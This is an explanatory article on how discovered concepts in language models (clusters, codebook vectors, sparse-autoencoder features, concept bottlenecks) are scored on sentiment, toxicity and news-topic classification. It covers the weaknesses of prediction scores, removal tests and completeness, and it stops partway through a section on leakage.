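# Judging discovered concepts by sentiment, toxicity and topic classification

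## Discovered concepts and how a classification task can score them

A language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative computes long lists of numbers between reading the words and producing a label, and nobody designed those numbers to have a meaning. Some interpretability methods search them for concepts, which are groups of words, or directions in the space of the numbers, that seem to stand for something a person could name, such as complaints about a plot or the vocabulary of baseball. Many papers score the concepts on text classification, most often with the ERASER movie reviews (sentiment), the Jigsaw comments (toxicity) and AG News (topic). A high score could mean that people can understand the concepts, that the model relies on them, or only that they carry information about the label, which is a much weaker claim.

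### From a review to a sentence vector

A human reader would label this invented review negative: "Sold as entertainment, but the plot drags and the jokes fall flat." The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes two main parts in each layer of a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Attention adds information from the surrounding words to each token's list, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list on its own.

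A word's hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds for it at a given layer. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models used in much of this research, have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. Because attention mixes in context, "entertainment" has one hidden state in this review and a different one in a review containing "first-rate entertainment".

To label the whole review, the model needs a single hidden state that represents it, called the sentence vector. BERT and RoBERTa place a classification marker, usually written CLS, at the start of every text and predict the label from that marker's hidden state in the last layer. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, which generate text word by word, have no such marker, so researchers construct the sentence vector in different ways. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues,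 2025) averages the hidden states of all the tokens, while *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state of the final token.

Developers train BERT and RoBERTa on large amounts of general text, then fine-tune them on labelled reviews until their outputs match the human labels. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, most of all near the output. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) follows the most influential token of a negative review through a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on sentiment. At the bottom of the network, the token's neighbours were comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. By layer 6 they were mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, the most influential token was the classification marker, and its neighbours were the markers of other, similar reviews.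 Almost all the groups in that layer came from reviews that shared a label. A concept from the last layer of a fine-tuned model will therefore tend to match the label, whatever method finds it.

### Three ways of finding concepts

A discovered concept is a cluster, codebook vector or feature that a method finds in a model's hidden states without anyone having named it beforehand. Older studies instead started from a list of human-chosen concepts, such as parts of speech, and tested for each with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the concept from a trained model's hidden states. These studies could not find anything missing from the list. The word "concept" is used loosely here. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) use it for any meaningful group of words, even words that begin with "anti". *Propositional Interpretability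 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some of the units these methods find are not concepts in the philosopher's sense. Some may correspond to whole propositions, and others to information that is useful to the network but hard to interpret.

Dalvi and colleagues introduced the clustering approach. They ran about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences through BERT and grouped each layer's hidden states with agglomerative hierarchical clustering. This algorithm starts with each hidden state in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread inside clusters, until a set number remain (1,000 in their case). One cluster held decimal numbers that expressed percentages, and another held decimal numbers that expressed sums of money. In 2024, Yu and colleagues built on this approach with LACOAT, a method for explaining single predictions.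 It groups the hidden states of the training reviews, including those of the classification markers, into 400 clusters, then finds the tokens that most influenced a new prediction and assigns each to a cluster. Agglomerative clustering needs memory that grows with the square of the number of hidden states, and 200,000 of them need about 400 gigabytes. The usual substitute is K-means, which needs less memory because it compares each hidden state only with a fixed number of cluster centres.

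A codebook method learns concepts by compressing a language model's hidden states. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 version, an encoder slightly reshapes each hidden state, a quantizer replaces the result with the nearest of about 400 learned vectors, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original state from that vector. During training, each codebook vector moves toward the average of the states assigned to it, so similar states end up sharing a vector. The language model stays fixed. Garg and colleagues use a variant that takes hidden states from a lower layer and rebuilds those of a higher one. In their movie-review experiment, the quantizer assigned the word "entertainment" to vector 137 in a negative review and to vector 73 in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91 percent of the tokens assigned to vector 137, and positive reviews supplied 97 percent of those assigned to vector 73. These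 percentages are the vectors' label purity, the share of a concept's members that come from texts with the concept's most common label.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several concepts per word, each with a strength. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the basic form in *SAEBench*. An encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state as x̂ = Df + c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the second penalises activity in f, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of hidden states, called a feature. One SAE in their collection has about 65,000 features for hidden states of 2,304 numbers, and typically between 20 and 200 features are active at once. In the invented review, an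 SAE might represent "entertainment" as a sum of features for film vocabulary, marketing language and disappointment. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, show a feature from a news-topic classifier that is active on sports statistics.

Clustering, codebooks and SAEs are all used to describe an existing model. A concept bottleneck is a new classifier that predicts the label through a layer of concept values. Given the invented review, it might first compute values for "slow plot", "failed humour" and "good acting", and then compute the label from those values alone. These concepts don't explain how an earlier RoBERTa labels the same review. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, similarly note that an interpretable classifier built on SAE features does not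 necessarily explain the original language model. The bottleneck design also doesn't guarantee a true explanation of the new classifier's own behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be tested. Their example is attention weights, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on that view.

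### Two scores that come from the task

Suppose a clustering method groups the word "entertainment" from the invented review with "hype", "premise" and "potential". Nobody can look up whether that grouping is correct. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so the field relies on proxy measures. Yu and colleagues (2024) likewise report that no gold annotations exist for any part of LACOAT. People can inspect clusters by hand, but this is slow. Three annotators working for Dalvi and colleagues covered 279 of the 1,000 clusters from one layer of one model. They found 243 of them meaningful, which shows only that people saw a pattern in the words.

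Labelled datasets let researchers score discovered concepts without a list of the correct ones. The movie reviews in the ERASER benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) already carry a positive or negative label, so a researcher with a new method doesn't need to annotate anything. Anyone can run two methods on the same reviews and compare their scores. The scoring also takes little computation, since Karvonen and colleagues can score an SAE from stored hidden states without running the language model again.

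The prediction score measures how accurately a probe can predict the task label from concept values. The researcher runs the reviews through the model and records each word's cluster or codebook vector, or how active each SAE feature is. The researcher then trains the probe on the records from some of the reviews and measures its accuracy on the rest. Karvonen and colleagues restrict the probe to the one, two or five features whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. If a single feature is enough to predict sentiment, the SAE has isolated something close to sentiment, even though it was trained without labels.

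The removal test deletes a concept from a hidden state x, usually the sentence vector, and measures how the prediction changes. The researcher represents the concept by a vector v, such as the average hidden state of a cluster. LACOAT subtracts v from x. More recent papers use a projection, x′ = x − (x·v / ‖v‖²)v, which leaves x′ with no component along v. The model's own output layer, or in some papers a probe, then predicts the label again from x′. The researcher reports the fall in accuracy, the change in confidence or the share of labels that flip, and repeats the test with a random vector as a control. In LACOAT's tests, removing the concept flipped up to 46 percent of labels, while removing a random vector flipped almost none.

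### Four claims about one feature

Papers that report either score often say that the model "learned" or "uses" the concepts. This wording conflates four claims that Lamsiyah and colleagues separate in their survey of 138 SAE studies: recoverability (the method found structure that is really there), semantic interpretability (the feature has a meaning that someone can state and test), mechanistic faithfulness (the feature is part of the model's own computation) and behavioural utility (the feature helps with some task). Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, an SAE feature, S, might be active on "fall flat" in the invented review and on similar wording elsewhere.

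S might exactly match a real direction in the hidden states, but that direction might respond to a mixture of tone, tense and word position that nobody can describe. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have learned relations between words that people cannot understand. If the direction does not affect the later layers and is active in only one review in ten thousand, S captures real structure but has no role in the label and no practical value.

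S might instead have a description, "wording that expresses disappointment", that correctly predicts its activity on every new review. Even so, S could be a blend of two directions that are separate in the model, and the output layer might not use it. S may also predict the label poorly, because favourable reviews mention disappointment too ("I expected to be let down").

The model might compute the label partly through S even if S captures only an arbitrary part of the underlying structure. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the pressure for few active features causes this fault, called feature absorption. For example, S could represent "negative verdict, except where the word 'boring' occurs", with a separate feature covering the exceptions. The obvious description, "negative verdict", then fails on some reviews for no visible reason. Deleting S may not change any labels either, because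 a redundant pathway can make a feature dispensable even though the model uses it, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note.

A concept can be useful for classification even if the model doesn't use it to compute its output. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example that can be adapted to sentiment. Suppose a hidden state consists of three numbers, and the model's "negative" score is the sum of the second and third. A negative review has the hidden state (2, 0, 1) and a positive one (0, 0, 0), so their scores are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the reviews but has no effect on the score. The second could affect the score but is zero in both, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the third.

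Now let S be the direction (1, 1, 0). It separates the two reviews perfectly, so it earns a high prediction score. Copying the negative review's component along S into the positive review gives (1, 1, 0) and raises that review's score from 0 to 1, as if S controlled the verdict. A removal test is also misleading. Projecting S out of the negative review leaves (1, −1, 1), and that review's score drops from 1 to 0. Both edits push the middle number to a value it has in neither review, and they don't change the last number, which produced the original verdict.

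Since the claims come apart, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for each kind of claim:

| Claim about the feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the stated meaning | A label that rests on selected examples where the feature is active | The description predicts activity on unseen positive and negative examples | The description also passes hard near-misses and counterexamples, and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
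| It predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on held-out data, next to a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounding and data leakage |
| It has a role in the mechanism | The feature is active together with others, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Counterfactual texts, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways or of dependencies within a circuit |
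| It gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally well-tuned rival methods, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Recoverability has no row of its own. Researchers can test it directly only on synthetic data in which they planted the structure. A prediction score on held-out reviews, compared with a sensible baseline, is moderate evidence that a feature predicts sentiment, but it isn't evidence for the mechanism row. A removal test with a random control belongs in the middle column of the mechanism row. The three-number example shows why stronger evidence would also require tests of other pathways.

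### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it names what the model used to reach its output. It is plausible if it looks convincing to a person or a judging model, whether or not it is true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model's prediction was correct. "The jokes fall flat" is a plausible reason for calling the invented review negative. If the model actually reacted to the words "Sold as", that explanation is unfaithful, and most readers would find the faithful one odd.

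Jacovi and Goldberg use a fictional system to show that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful to the model. The system highlights random content words when the model's prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions because sensible-looking explanations accompany correct predictions, yet no highlight reflects what the model did. They conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about it somewhere.

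In one of their guidelines, they argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human-provided labels, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. This is a problem for grading by classification, since a prediction score normally relies on those labels. If RoBERTa calls the invented review positive, a faithful explanation must name whatever produced that error, but the probe gets credit for finding signs of "negative". Removal tests avoid the problem when they count changes in the model's own label or confidence. They don't avoid it when they report accuracy alone, because a deletion that corrects one wrong prediction cancels out a deletion that makes a correct one wrong.

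## What the movie-review, toxicity and news datasets can measure

The movie reviews come from early research on sentiment, the toxic comments from a public competition to detect abuse, and the news items from a collection of articles sorted by subject. None of the three datasets was built to test discovered concepts. Garg and colleagues use all three at the same sizes as Yu and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. The accuracies in the table are for BERT and RoBERTa after Yu and colleagues fine-tuned them on each task.

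| Dataset | Labels | Training items | Development items | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER movie reviews | negative, positive | 13,878 | 856 | 93.74% | 95.98% |
| Jigsaw comments | non-toxic, toxic | 9,000 | 800 | 91.30% | 91.66% |
| AG News | four topics | 16,000 | 1,200 | 94.88% | 95.18% |

### The movie reviews and their marked passages

Bo Pang and Lillian Lee released the 2,000 reviews in 2004, half favourable and half unfavourable. They took the reviews from an internet archive and derived each label from the reviewer's rating of the film, so the label is the reviewer's own overall verdict. Omar Zaidan and Jason Eisner later published a version with marked passages that support the label, and DeYoung and colleagues adopted it for ERASER to compare models' explanations with reasons people had given.

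An average review has 774 tokens in 37 sentences. In the training reviews, the marked passages cover about 9 percent of the text. They are enough to justify the label, but they don't include everything that supports it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the supporting text in the test reviews. In 50 validation reviews that were also marked exhaustively, the passages cover 19 percent of the text, compared with 7 percent in the other 150. Annotators also disagree somewhat about which text is evidence. Across 96 reviews, their word-by-word agreement averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

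ERASER scores an explanation in two ways. It can compare the words that the explanation picks out with the words that people marked, which measures plausibility. It can also delete words and watch the model's confidence, which is meant to measure faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

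- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives the invented review from the previous section a 0.95 probability of being negative, and an explanation picks out "the jokes fall flat". If the probability drops to 0.60 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the probability is 0.90 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but redundant evidence can make comprehensiveness low even when sufficiency is good. If "the plot drags" kept the probability at 0.94 after "the jokes fall flat" was removed, comprehensiveness would be only 0.01, while sufficiency would still be 0.05. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results.

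On the movie reviews, different methods did best on the two kinds of score. LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's answers on altered copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for a random ordering of the words. But attention weights agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME and attention weights had nearly the same sufficiency (0.093 and 0.097).

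Accuracy was a poor guide to agreement with people as well. DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of a model that first selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained on the human marks scored 0.124 for matching whole passages, and the version trained only on sentiment labels scored 0.012. Their classification scores were 0.914 and 0.920. (Counting single words instead of passages reverses the order of the agreement scores, which is another reason not to expect much from any one of these numbers.)

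### How 2,000 reviews became 13,878 items

The concept studies use ERASER's sentiment labels but not its explanation measures. ERASER removes words from the text, but Garg and colleagues remove a concept from a hidden state, and they don't compare the result with the passages that people marked. Oddly, those passages appear to be the texts that the models read.

The evidence is that the counts match. DeYoung and colleagues report exactly 13,878 marked passages in the 1,600 training reviews, averaging 7.7 tokens each. Splitting those reviews into sentences would have produced about 59,000 items. The development and test counts fit too. In the 2024 LACOAT paper, Yu and colleagues list 1,516 development items and 2,726 test items for fine-tuning. The 200 development reviews therefore average 7.6 items each, the same rate as in the 150 validation reviews without exhaustive marks. The test set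 averages nearly 14 items per review because hired annotators marked those reviews exhaustively.

The conversion is also easy, because TensorFlow's *movie rationales*, a packaged copy of the data, stores the review, the label and the marked passages in separate fields. It was also useful in practice, since BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the average review is longer than that. Yu and colleagues call their items "sentences", and some of the items that Garg and colleagues print are complete sentences, such as "Matthew Modine is quite simply terrible." So each item is very probably a marked passage, or perhaps the sentence around it, with the label of the review it came from. This is an inference from the counts, but it is hard to see how else three separate figures would agree.

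If the inference is right, the task differs from classifying full reviews. An annotator has already removed about nine tenths of each review, including most of the plot summary, cast lists and digressions, and kept the text that reveals the verdict. A method that searches the hidden states of such text will find many concepts related to sentiment, partly because the text contains little else. The human marks also can't serve their original purpose of testing whether an explanation locates the decisive passage, because that passage is now the whole input.

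The items are not independent either. On average, nearly nine come from the same review and share its film, writer and label, so the 13,878 items are less varied than the same number of independent items would be. However, DeYoung and colleagues kept the reviews in the training, validation and test sets separate.

Individual passages can also be mislabelled. Yu and colleagues examined test items that the model had apparently misclassified and concluded that many were mislabelled. One passage labelled "positive" dwells on a film's shortcomings. A critical remark in a generally favourable review would produce this error if the passage inherited the review's label. Other items are hard to classify because their wording is mixed. Garg and colleagues show a negative item that RoBERTa classified as positive. It describes a film as not "so bad" but leaving the impression that it could have been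 better.

The studies filter the words before searching for concepts. Yu and colleagues drop every word that occurs fewer than five times and keep 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each remaining word, along with every item's classification marker. Yu and colleagues apply the same filter in 2026. This keeps the computation for clustering manageable and stops common words from dominating the data. It also means that a rare but informative word of criticism can't belong to any concept, however clearly the model represents it.

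### Two datasets called Jigsaw

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has organised more than one competition on toxic comments, and papers sometimes use its name for the dataset from any of them. The three concept studies all cite the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge of 2017–18. Its dataset contains comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The examples from Garg and colleagues reflect this source, mentioning reverted edits, vandalised pages and a bot called ClueBot NG. Crowd workers judged the comments, and the competition released six yes-or-no labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The concept studies use only two classes, toxic and non-toxic.

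Civil Comments is a later and much larger collection of comments from news websites, which Jigsaw used for a second competition in 2019. It records the share of annotators who found each comment toxic and, for part of the collection, which identity groups the comment mentions. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses this dataset to test a concept bottleneck that reads concept values from several layers of a model. The paper's toxicity scores are therefore not comparable with scores on the Wikipedia comments, even if both are labelled "Jigsaw".

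The proportion of toxic comments also differs. In the full Wikipedia data, only about one comment in ten is toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 90 percent of the time. The 9,000 training and 800 development comments in the concept studies seem to be roughly balanced, since a probe that Garg and colleagues trained on RoBERTa's earliest hidden states, which held almost nothing about toxicity, scored 49.6 percent. RoBERTa's 91.66 percent is thus far better than guessing on these comments, but on the full data it would barely beat a classifier that never flagged anything.

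The best-known flaw in toxicity datasets is that abusive comments mention groups such as gay people or Muslims more often than ordinary comments do. A model can therefore learn to treat a group's name as evidence of abuse and flag harmless statements in which people describe themselves. Ranjbar and colleagues note that toxicity models may rely on identity mentions, strongly negative language or pragmatic context (the situation in which something is said), which can cause false alarms and errors concentrated on particular groups. They describe Civil Comments as a benchmark designed to expose this kind of bias, and try to reduce the bias by adjusting concept values.

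A discovered concept can score well by matching a bias in the dataset. For example, a feature might be active whenever a comment mentions gay people. If such comments are disproportionately toxic in the dataset, the feature helps a probe predict the label. If the classifier has learned the same shortcut, deleting the feature will also change some of the classifier's outputs. Both scores go up because the data and the model share the bias. Finding this feature would be very useful to someone auditing the classifier, but the scores are not evidence that the feature means "toxic".

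Disagreement among annotators is a different problem, because there may be no correct label. People differ over how to label sarcasm, swearing between friends and harsh political criticism. A yes-or-no label can be the same for a six-to-four split as for a unanimous vote. Civil Comments keeps the split until someone applies a threshold to it, but the 2017–18 labels don't. A concept for sarcasm could be coherent and still predict the label badly because annotators disagreed about sarcastic comments.

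Some individual items also look odd. Garg and colleagues list a comment under "toxic" that thanks another editor for blocking a vandal. Their table does not make clear whether the annotators or RoBERTa chose that label, which would be hard to defend in either case. The codebook vector assigned to "thank" in that comment had a label purity of 62 percent. In a non-toxic comment that also said "thank you", the word was assigned to a vector whose members came entirely from non-toxic texts. The difference could reflect a subtle distinction between two uses of "thank", or it could be the effect of a bad label.

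### AG News and its keywords

Antonio Gulli collected the articles behind AG News from many online news sources. In 2015 Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun made a benchmark from the four largest categories: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, each with a headline and a short description. The concept studies use 16,000 training and 1,200 development items.

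Each news article's label is the category under which it was already filed, so no annotator had to read it and choose the best of the four topics. This made the dataset cheap to build, but it also made some of the labels arbitrary. An article about a software company's takeover bid could reasonably be Business or Science/Technology, and one about sanctions on oil exports could be World or Business. A classifier that picks the other reasonable topic is marked wrong. Likewise, a concept for corporate takeovers may include articles filed under both Business and Science/Technology, which lowers its label purity without making it less clear to a reader.

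The topic of most articles can be identified from their vocabulary. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, reached about 89 percent on their test set. Also counting short sequences of words, and giving more weight to distinctive ones, raised this to about 92 percent. So a method can get most of the way to RoBERTa's 95.18 percent with concepts that are little more than lists of keywords ("coach", "shares", "minister").

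A single keyword can still mislead. Garg and colleagues looked for words that their method assigned to different codebook vectors depending on the label of the text. "Sydney" went to a vector with 84 percent Sports tokens in an item about Olympic gymnasts, and to one with 80 percent Business tokens in an item about a mining company. The split was less clear for "process", which went to a vector with 98 percent Sports tokens in an item about a footballer's appeal, and to one with only 57 percent World tokens in an item about talks between India and Pakistan. These cases show that context affects the assignment, but they are the most extreme examples that Garg and colleagues could find, so they are weak evidence of how often the topic depends on more than individual words.

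AG News is a common choice partly because earlier researchers used it. Ranjbar and colleagues include it because they can compare their results with those of two earlier concept methods, CB-LLM and HI-Concept, and benchmarks for SAE features also use it.

### How much room is left

A prediction score can separate two concept methods only if there is a gap between the scores of a trivial method and a perfect one. On AG News, the better word-counting classifier scores about 3 points below fine-tuned RoBERTa. The gap is larger on the movie data, where Pang and Lee obtained about 87 percent in 2004 from the words in whole reviews, compared with RoBERTa's 95.98 percent, although the two figures come from different items. DeYoung and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.970 on whole reviews with a 2019 model that added a recurrent network to BERT, which left very little room for improvement.

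Larger models don't automatically do better. Garg and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning the models first. Calculating from their reported accuracies and percentage drops, the probes originally scored roughly 87 to 91 percent on the movie data, 83 to 85 percent on toxicity and 89 to 90 percent on news. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scores higher on all three. Today's strongest models would probably do well on these tasks, but they can match wrong or arbitrary labels only by luck or by learning the dataset's labeling patterns.

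Small differences between methods can be due to chance. On 800 comments, an accuracy near 92 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2 points in either direction, and a one-point lead is eight comments. The margin on the difference between two methods is narrower when they are tested on the same comments and make mostly the same mistakes, but few papers report how much the mistakes overlap. Training also adds variation. Yu and colleagues (2024) reported 94.53 percent for BERT on the movie data, while Yu and colleagues (2026) reported 93.74 percent. That gap is larger than the one between BERT and RoBERTa on either toxicity or news.

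Scores on different datasets are hard to compare because chance levels differ. RoBERTa's codebook vectors in Garg and colleagues had an average label purity of 0.691 on the movie data and 0.353 on AG News. Random assignment would give 0.50 and 0.25, so both results are about 1.4 times chance. Removal tests have other problems, but they have a wider range than prediction scores because accuracy can fall from 95 percent to chance or below.

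### One bit of sentiment, two bits of news

Even a perfectly labelled dataset with plenty of headroom would test very little of what a concept method finds. The uncertainty in a label Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible label. Two equally common labels give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The information that a method's concepts C carry about the label, I(Y; C), cannot exceed H(Y). Collecting ten times as many reviews would make the estimate of this information more precise, but would not raise the 1-bit limit.

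A codebook can carry far more information than a binary sentiment label. If a model's tokens are spread evenly over 400 vectors, each assignment carries log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, and sentiment can account for at most one of them. The prediction score would be the same whether the remaining 7.6 bits distinguished complaints about acting from complaints about pacing or were just noise.

The limit also explains why one concept can make all the others irrelevant to the score. The information two concepts give about the label is I(Y; C₁, C₂) = I(Y; C₁) + I(Y; C₂ | C₁), where the last term is what C₂ adds once C₁ is known. If C₁ is a feature for "negative verdict" that always matches the label, it provides the whole bit and the last term is zero. In the invented review, features for "slow plot" and "failed humour" would then add nothing to the score, whether they were excellent concepts or meaningless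 ones.

LACOAT's clusters come close to this situation. Yu and colleagues counted a cluster as belonging to a label if more than 90 percent of its tokens came from texts with that label. In the last layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa, 254 of the 400 clusters were negative, 126 were positive and 20 were mixed. Randomly shuffling the members of the 254 negative clusters among themselves would erase any pattern that made one cluster about dialogue and another about special effects. But nearly every shuffled cluster would still consist mostly of tokens from negative texts, so a probe given only the cluster numbers would predict sentiment about as well as before.

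The reverse happens in the middle of the network. At layer 6 of the same model, 45 clusters were negative, one was positive and 354 were mixed. Some clusters ought to be mixed, such as one of comparative adjectives, because "better" and "worse" occur in both kinds of review, or one of actors' names. Judging concepts by the sentiment label would still count them as failures, along with most of the others at this layer.

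Four topics allow only a slightly finer test. A concept for baseball and another for tennis both count as Sports, so a method gets no credit for telling them apart. The method also doesn't need one concept per topic. Suppose one feature is active on every World and Sports item, and a second on every World and Business item. Both are active for World, only the first for Sports, only the second for Business, and neither for Science/Technology. A simple probe could identify all four topics from these two features and score 100 percent, although neither feature matches what a newspaper reader would call a topic.

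## Accuracy of predictions made from concepts

The best argument for the prediction score is that if a classifier classifies text using a handful of concepts, the values of those concepts should be enough to reproduce its outputs. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) turned this argument into a measure called completeness, which compares the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the model they are supposed to explain.

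### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues cut a trained classifier in two at one of its layers. The lower part turns a text into hidden states, and the upper part turns hidden states into a label. Each concept is a direction in the space of hidden states. Its value for a piece of text is the dot product of that direction with the hidden state, or zero if the product falls below a threshold. A small network then tries to rebuild the hidden states from the concept values, and the upper part of the classifier predicts a label from the rebuilt states. Completeness is

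η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

A score of 0 means that predictions made from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy. The score depends on the model as well as the dataset, because the prediction passes through the model's own upper layers, whereas an ordinary probe predicts labels directly from concept values.

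In the text experiment, a four-layer convolutional network classified IMDB movie reviews with 90 percent accuracy. Yeh and colleagues treated every ten consecutive words as one piece of text, searched for four concepts and reached a completeness of 0.97. Since chance accuracy is 50 percent, the four concepts alone must have given an accuracy of about 88.8 percent. Common words near the first concept included "worst", "awful" and "waste", while those near the fourth included "excellent", "perfectly" and "wonderful". The second concept covered milder complaints, with words like "not" and "too". The third was vaguer and mostly positive, and many of its passages were about plots.

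Yeh and colleagues also added five of a concept's typical phrases to the end of every test review. The classifier's average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 without added phrases. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from the first concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from the fourth. The classifier therefore responds to this wording, but almost any sentiment classifier would respond to "worst ever", whatever its internal concepts were.

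Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, so it can reveal gaps that scores for single concepts would miss. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of features are present, where each feature occurs in half of the inputs, independently of the others. Someone who knows every feature except one can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last feature raises it to 1. They divide the credit within a set using ConceptSHAP, which averages how much a concept adds to completeness over all the subsets it could join. In the movie experiment, the second concept received slightly more credit than the first (0.306 and 0.280), although its phrases changed the classifier's score much less. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept captures mildly negative reviews that the first misses.

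They did not expect completeness alone to produce understandable concepts. Their training objective has a separate term that pulls each concept toward its nearest pieces of text and pushes the concepts away from one another. They also prove that, under assumptions they call extremely stringent, principal components maximise a measure closely related to completeness. Principal components are the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and people often can't make sense of them.

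Yeh and colleagues suggest that when completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the model may be relying on ideas that are hard to explain. The method may instead have found a scrambled version of concepts that people would understand.

### Scrambled concepts predict just as well

Let h be the list of a text's concept values and w the weights of a linear probe, so that the probe's output is w·h plus a constant. Now multiply h by any invertible matrix A, which replaces every concept with a mixture of the old ones. A probe with weights A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w) gives the same output as before:

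(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h

Suppose the invented review about the dragging plot has a value of 2 for "slow plot" and 1 for "failed humour", and a probe for negative verdicts gives them weights of 3 and 1. The output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The two concepts can be replaced with their sum and their difference, which are 3 and 1 for this review. A probe with weights of 2 and 1 then outputs 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and it matches the first probe on every other review too. But the second new concept is "how much slower the plot is than the jokes are unfunny", which nobody would offer as an explanation. With 400 concepts and a random A, nobody could say what any single value meant.

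The probes give identical outputs for every text, so they have the same accuracy and confidence. This argument assumes that the probe is free to choose its weights. If training penalises the sum of the squared weights, a general mixture can change the result, but a pure rotation can't, because rotating a list of weights doesn't change its length. A penalty on the weights' absolute values depends on how the concepts are mixed, and so does a limit on the number of features the probe may use.

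A similar problem arises with a single yes-or-no concept. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that when the concept c and the model's output m can each be only +1 or −1, the accuracy term in completeness reduces to

½ + ½ Σ |E[m | c]| P(c)

where the sum runs over the two values of c. Say that a concept is present in half of the reviews, and that the model calls 90 percent of those positive and 20 percent of the others. The average outputs are 0.8 and −0.6, so the score is ½ + ½ (0.8 × ½ + 0.6 × ½) = 0.85. Swapping "present" and "absent" changes nothing. Any other concept that divides the reviews in the same proportions also scores 0.85, whatever it is about.

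*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced learned concept directions with the same number of random ones, a test close to scrambling. To build a post-hoc bottleneck, developers project an existing model's hidden states onto a set of concept directions and train a classifier on the projections. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and learned concepts did only marginally better than random ones.

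If there are at least as many random directions as numbers in the hidden state, the projection almost certainly loses no information, and the classifier can undo it. With fewer directions, some information is lost, but a random projection onto a few hundred directions roughly preserves the relative distances between texts, so sports articles that were far from business articles stay far from them. A prediction score therefore needs a baseline from a random bottleneck of the same size, because only the margin above that baseline can be due to the choice of concepts.

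### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

The scrambled concepts above have no names, so nobody would mistake them for an explanation. Concepts in a bottleneck usually have names, but their values can carry information about the label that the names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage.

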